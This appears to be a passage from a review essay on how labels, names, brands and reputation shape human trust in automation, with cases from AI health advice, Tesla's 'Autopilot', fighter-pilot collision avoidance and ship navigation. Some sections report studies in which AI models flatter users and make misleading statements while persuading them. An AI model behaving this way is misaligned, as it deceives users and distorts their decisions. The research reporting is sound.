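Developers often present the same model as a general assistant in one product and as a tutor, lawyer or nurse in another. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, came closest to testing the effect of such a label. They told 1,502 American adults that health advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. Participants read about someone trying to lower their cholesterol, someone with chest discomfort and someone considering freezing her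 eggs.

Participants found advice from the human nurse more credible than the same advice from either AI. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, the "AI nurse" label did not raise trust above that in the general chatbot. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not identify the source, so inattention cannot explain the result.

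This null result seems to conflict with the older finding that viewers preferred programmes on "specialist" televisions. But the two AI descriptions also differed in familiarity, since many participants would have known or used ChatGPT and the AI nurse was new to them. The specialist title may have raised trust while the product's unfamiliarity lowered it by a similar amount. Testing this would require comparing a familiar product with and without the title, or two unfamiliar products of which only one has it.

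In some comparisons, the content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Participants found advice more credible when it matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort, than when it was accurate but surprising. People who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than others did. An "AI nurse" could therefore gain trust from the patients who trust the health system least, and averages across all patients would hide this.

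Researchers know even less about the effect of a maker's name. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The students chose which pair to compare and knew which model had written each answer. This resembles ordinary use, but a student who preferred one answer may have been responding to its content, the brand or past experience with the product. Showing the same answers without names to another group would have separated the effect of the brand from that of the content.

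The role in which an AI is presented can change beliefs other than trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to short informational videos. Presenting language models as companions changed the mental capacities viewers attributed to them. Someone who thinks a model has intentions may draw different conclusions about its purpose, one of Lee and See's three bases of trust, even if she expects the same accuracy from it.

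### Lower trust with the same reliance

Labels that warn about an AI have changed people's opinions of it more than their decisions. The preregistered experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) involved 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Participants saw no label, a label saying they were dealing with an AI, a label saying it was sycophantic, or a label that also explained how sycophancy could affect them. The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The other two reduced trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morality by slightly more, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

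An adviser's manner may affect reliance less than designers expect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a conversational AI was and how closely it tailored its replies to the user. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust the study measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed its advice.

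People can have practical reasons to rely heavily on a system they trust little. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it when they were stuck at night and had nobody else to ask. A warning label would not change the fact that their only alternative was no help at all.

### Correcting a human expert

An AI may also check someone else's advice. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning courses with a human academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic alert from the AI. The final schedule was always correct.

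After a mistake, participants trusted the human adviser less and were less willing to return, but their trust in the AI that had caught the mistake did not rise significantly. Kim and colleagues infer that participants held the human adviser responsible for the advice, although they did not ask participants about responsibility directly. On this view, trust depended more on who was the adviser and who was the assistant than on what each contributed to the result.

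Ordinary learning could produce the same asymmetry. In the earlier weighted average, a person who expects 90% accuracy as firmly as if she had seen 20 cases would raise that estimate to 90.5% after one success and lower it to 86% after one error. The adviser had made a visible error, while the AI had only performed as participants probably expected. The AI was never wrong, and each participant saw only one case. An experiment with repeated cases and occasional AI errors could test whether the assistant's role prevents it from earning trust.

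### Uneven ability, changing versions and fluent writing

A single label suits a language model less well than a baggage detector, because the model does many unrelated tasks and does some better than others. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 rarely made false statements when arguing for a true answer, but nearly half of the conversations containing such statements were about one question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. The model repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on such a ball, but the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. A user who had watched it handle probability well would have had no reason to expect this error. The label "AI specialist" would not help her either unless someone had tested the system on the tasks the label implies.

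Like a detector's label, a product's name can stay the same after the version people tested is replaced. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Experiment 4, so Jones and colleagues switched to GPT-5. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 did so in 8%. When arguing for false answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often, in 84% of conversations compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The researchers knew the model had changed because they had to select it by name, but users of a product that keeps its name may not know when the model behind it changes.

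Suppose a user has checked 100 answers from an assistant and found 80 correct. The developer then replaces the model with one that is right 95% of the time, and she finds 19 of its next 20 answers correct. If she treats the two versions as one system, she will expect (80 + 19)/120, or 82.5%. If she knows about the change and counts only the new version's answers, she will expect 95%, but based on only 20 answers. If she does not know about the change, her experience-based trust in the old version has become a kind of analogical trust in the new one, based on their shared name.

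Writing style can lead people to place an adviser in a category even when it has no label. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could not tell doctors' answers to medical questions from a language model's. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, probably because fluent, orderly explanation has long been a sign of expertise. A person needs knowledge to explain something that way, but a language model can write a wrong answer just as fluently as a right one.

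Flattery was also associated with greater persuasion in Jones and colleagues' conversations. When the model flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that she would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how she had opened the conversation. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so something else that accompanied it may have persuaded people. If flattery itself has an effect, a screener could come to trust an assistant because of its manner rather than its title or record.

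## Surveys and observations of systems in use

Drivers, pilots and plant operators can lose their jobs or lives by wrongly trusting a machine. They also use the same system for months or years, take courses on it and hear colleagues talk about it. Experiments reproduce little of this, which is why Lee and See doubted that laboratory findings on category-based trust would hold in workplaces. Surveys, interviews and accident reports show how people regard systems under these conditions, but they can rarely separate the effect of a label from that of experience. Car owners, for example, are not randomly assigned a brand, and by the time a researcher interviews them they have seen the advertising, heard the news and driven thousands of miles.

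### What drivers infer from a name

Many new cars can keep their lane, their speed and their distance from the car ahead. Engineers class such systems as Level 2 on a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to act.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a survey of what drivers infer from the names of driving automation systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two names chosen at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. Drivers heard only the names, without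 the makers or any description, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

Forty-eight percent of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other systems. The share who thought a behaviour was safe was also highest for "Autopilot" on every other behaviour in the survey, including texting and reading a book, while the other four names differed less from one another. About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of more than 5 points on the question about hands would rarely occur by chance.

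Because interviewers chose the names at random and few respondents had driven a Level 2 car, the survey resembles a label-only experiment with a much better sample. But it measured beliefs about safe behaviour and did not record anyone's driving. It also cannot show which category "Autopilot" brought to mind. Some respondents may have thought of airliners, while others may have recognised Tesla's product and based their answers on what they had heard about the company.

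The names also misled drivers about how the systems differed. Four of the five systems warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel. The fifth, Super Cruise, used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, so hands-free driving conflicted least with its design. Yet the share of drivers who called hands-free driving safe was at least 15 percentage points higher for "Autopilot" than for "Super Cruise". A driver who based their trust on the names would have ranked these two systems in the wrong order.

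A maker's name can also raise expectations of a product that nobody can yet buy. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, surveyed drivers online about Level 5 cars and found that those who trusted a car brand more also had more initial trust in its future self-driving system. Respondents could not have based their trust in the system on its record. But the same people rated both the brand and the system, so a general tendency among some respondents to give higher ratings could account for part of the link, as in Merritt and Ilgen's study.

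### Whether driving corrects the name

Drivers can learn from experience how reliable a system is only if they notice when it is not working. Otherwise, they will remember it as more reliable than it was. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a Mercedes-Benz with lane centering and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Almost everyone could tell when the car had changed speed or detected a vehicle. With or without a short briefing on the display, most had trouble understanding what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of the system's range. Most of those without the briefing also failed to recognise that lane centering was inactive.

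The road study in the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) tested whether an initial description still shapes drivers' understanding of a system after they have used it. The researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and trained them on Super Cruise under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised the system's capabilities and convenience, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information. Participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them.

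The "AutonoDrive" group was more likely to believe that the system would react to a construction worker standing in the road, although all the training material stated that it would not. On the highway, these participants kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, they were also more likely to take five seconds or more to respond, and a car at 60 mph travels 440 feet in five seconds.

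Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) report in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* that most of the differences in expectations persisted after the drive, and according to the AAA Foundation, some increased. In Mayer's warehouse experiment, by contrast, the description affected dependence only during the first session. Feedback probably explains the difference. Mayer's participants saw the system perform the task described to them. The drivers spent little more than half an hour on the highway and are unlikely to have met a worker standing in their lane, so they probably saw nothing that contradicted their belief about that hazard.

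The study changed the name and the emphasis of the training together, so it does not isolate the effect of the name. To separate the two, it could also have given some participants the "AutonoDrive" name with the cautious material and others the "DriveAssist" name with the enthusiastic material. The combined effect is still informative for a regulator, since a company usually chooses a product's name and advertising together.

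A laboratory study supports the finding that an initial description can affect behaviour for some time. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) first led 42 people to trust an automated car too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos in which the driver might have to take over. The system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Participants' ratings of their own trust soon followed the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on whether they had started with too much or too little trust. By contrast, the warning labels for flattering AI advisers lowered stated trust but barely changed how much the advice influenced people. A questionnaire can therefore miss a label's lasting effect on behaviour or suggest an effect that does not appear in behaviour.

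*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online survey of regular users, found that 89% trusted their car to maintain its speed and distance from the car ahead, and over 70% trusted it to stay centred in its lane. The gap suggests that users' trust varies somewhat by function, a distinction that a single name for the whole system cannot convey. But the survey may have missed people who stopped using the system because they disliked it. It also did not measure how well each car performed, so the percentages cannot be used to judge whether owners trusted their cars too much.

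IIHS links drivers' misunderstanding of "Autopilot" to fatal Tesla crashes in 2016, 2018 and 2019. In each crash, the system was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The name may have contributed, but earlier trips on which the drivers let go of the wheel without incident may have too. Researchers cannot separate these two influences using crash records alone.

### The California case over "Autopilot"

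California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to Tesla's promise on its website of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The case therefore combined a label with a description of what the system could do, as several of the experiments did.

The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, but IoT World Today's *Tesla Accused of False Advertising Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Features* (2022) describes complaints the agency filed in July 2022, so the later date may refer to a revised version. At a hearing in July 2025, Tesla's lawyer argued that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars need supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). An administrative law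 judge nevertheless found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

The California DMV announced its decision on 16 December in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties, putting the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the agency confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licences.

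Tesla still disputes the finding. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026), it filed a lawsuit dated 13 February, four days before the DMV's announcement, arguing that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser. Tesla is asking the Superior Court of California to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

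The judge wrote that the DMV could act against misleading advertising without evidence that it had deceived or harmed anyone, so the ruling does not establish what drivers believed. The survey and the road study are better evidence of that, and they weaken Tesla's defence. The "AutonoDrive" group had read an explicit statement of what the system could not do, and many still expected it to do those things. A clear warning in the manual can therefore fail to correct the impression given by the name and the advertising.

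Carscoops reports that Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada. If researchers compared drivers before and after the "Autopilot" name ended in California, any change in new buyers' driving could therefore come from the product rather than the name. The addition of "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" would be easier to study, provided that researchers compared drivers using the same version of the software.

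### Fighter pilots and ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. A pilot who trusts it too little may switch it off. Most pilots will never need it to save them, so few can judge from experience whether it would. They have to rely on training, what they know about its design and what other pilots tell them.

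In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm that avoided needless activations, manoeuvres that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated and verified the system's reliability. These factors mostly concern performance and process. However, test pilots see far more of a system's behaviour than the pilots who later receive it, and have less need to rely on its reputation.

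Needless activations matter because imminent crashes, like weapons in luggage, are rare. If a pilot is about to hit the ground on one in every 2,000 low passes, a system that activates needlessly on 1% of the safe passes will take control from her about 20 times for each time it might save her life.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarm systems. If pilots see Auto-GCAS as another ground warning, they may expect false alarms from it too, even before it first activates. In research on pilots that the paper summarises, one pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off. This resembles the perfect automation schema, but the remark was one person's prediction about other pilots. It might also reflect a reasonable fear, because a system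 that takes the controls at the wrong moment can endanger the aircraft, whereas a wrong answer about a simulated suitcase has no consequences for a student.

Reputation can also help a new system. Lyons (2015) listed it among the influences on initial trust, along with social and institutional norms, and noted that different factors may maintain trust later. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore asked F-16 pilots about the stories they had heard, the system's usability and how well they understood it. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) used the system's development history to examine the influence of culture and organisation. Such interviews can reveal sources of trust that an experimenter would not think to vary, but not how much each one contributed, because pilots may not know why they trust a system and the same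 pilot has usually had the training, heard the stories and flown with it.

Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions a report that Auto-GCAS had saved its first F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria, and adds that researchers hoped for more such articles as they worked to improve trust. A pilot whose aircraft carries the same system learns more from this story than from a label such as "proven technology", because the story is second-hand evidence about the system's record. But one save is weak evidence of a high success rate, since a system that catches 60% of dangerous descents will produce a first save almost as readily as one that catches 95%. News of saves also raises trust whether or not the system deserves it. To calibrate their trust, pilots would also need to hear about failures and needless activations, in proportion to how often they occur.

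In Bliss, Dunn and Fuller's experiment, gossip changed how people responded to alarms they had heard for themselves, which suggests that such stories can influence even experienced pilots. In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, Lyons reports no evidence that fighter pilots' bad experience with one technology affected their view of similar ones, though he cautions that this is a single study. In the laboratory, by contrast, a bad experience with one gauge did affect how students monitoring several gauges viewed the others.

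### What groups of workers expect

Stories and shared experience can give a group of workers the same starting expectations. Lee and See report that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the benefits of the new equipment. In her 1988 fieldwork, Shoshana Zuboff followed operators as their plants introduced computers. She found greater trust and acceptance in the work culture of those who had already been exposed to computer systems.

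That exposure combined at least two influences, direct experience of what computers could do and daily work among people who took them for granted. A newcomer who joined such a group with no experience of computers would help to separate the two influences. If she soon trusted the controllers as much as her colleagues did, she would probably have learned that trust from them. Field studies rarely find enough such newcomers, and the plants may also have differed in the quality of their equipment.

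In Riley's 1996 experiment, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, which supports Zuboff's finding with a more direct comparison. The pilots seem to have applied what they had learned from cockpit automation to the experimental system, which would make their trust in it analogical even though it came from long experience of other machines. However, Riley could not randomly assign participants to the two groups, and pilots differ from students in age, training and how airlines and air forces select them, so these differences could also explain the result.

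In experiments by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm than lay people did, which looks like the opposite pattern. Hobbs and colleagues likewise write that experts in the process being automated may trust a system less. Both patterns can occur if familiarity with automation raises trust in the machine while skill at the task raises confidence in oneself. A pilot then has reasons to rely on automation both more and less, and which prevails would depend on the task. Comparing pilots from highly automated cockpits with equally skilled pilots from simpler ones, on a task new to both groups, would isolate the effect of familiarity.

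National groups may also differ. Lee and See describe a questionnaire in which 501 Americans reported more general trust in other people, and gave more weight to reputation, than 1,136 Japanese did. Americans might therefore respond more to a system's reputation, but the questions were about people. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which Mexicans trusted automated decision aids more than Americans did, and in which a picture of a human expert on the screen influenced younger adults more than older ones. They stress that evidence on such differences is very limited.

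People who expect a lot of automation will not necessarily misuse it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to be complacent about automation, then had them watch for its failures. Lee and See report that, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of the failures and those who scored low only 18.7%. Similarly, Pop and colleagues' luggage screeners with high expectations adjusted their trust more when the aid's reliability changed. The pilots' greater reliance in Riley's experiment therefore does not by itself show overtrust.

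### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Lee and See open their review with two accidents in which people relied on a machine for too long. In one, pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. In the other, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course for many hours and ran aground.

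The grounding is a clear case of misuse, but the crew's inaction does not show why they trusted the system. The officers may have expected any modern navigation system to be accurate, or they may have learned to trust this one over many uneventful voyages. They may also have trusted it no more than it deserved and failed to check it for another reason, such as workload or habit. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of what each officer expected when he first used the system, what he had seen it do since, and how often he compared the position it gave with another source.

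Long use of a system would tend to hide any effect of its label. In the earlier example, one screener expected 90% accuracy from the "expert" detector and the other expected 60% from the "novice" one. Two officers who began with the same expectations about a system, held just as firmly, would expect 99% and 96% after 200 voyages without a visible error. Both would probably stop checking, and an investigator who interviewed them after an accident would find little evidence of what they had first heard about the system.

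That calculation counts every voyage without a visible error as a success, so it may overstate the navigation system's reliability. An officer who never compares the displayed position with landmarks, radar or depth soundings learns only that the ship arrived, and could have missed small errors on earlier voyages. He would feel that his trust came from long experience, but it would rest partly on an assumption about what such equipment can do. Category-based and experience-based trust are hard to separate in this case because the category affects how often he checks, and the checks determine what experience he gains.

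Accident reports also give a one-sided picture of how often people trust automation wrongly. They omit voyages on which a crew relied on the same equipment, checked nothing and arrived safely, so they cannot be used to estimate how risky such reliance is. They also rarely record disuse, because it often causes no accident. A paper mill that rejects a good controller loses output every year but has no event to investigate, and a fighter pilot who switches off Auto-GCAS will usually land safely.
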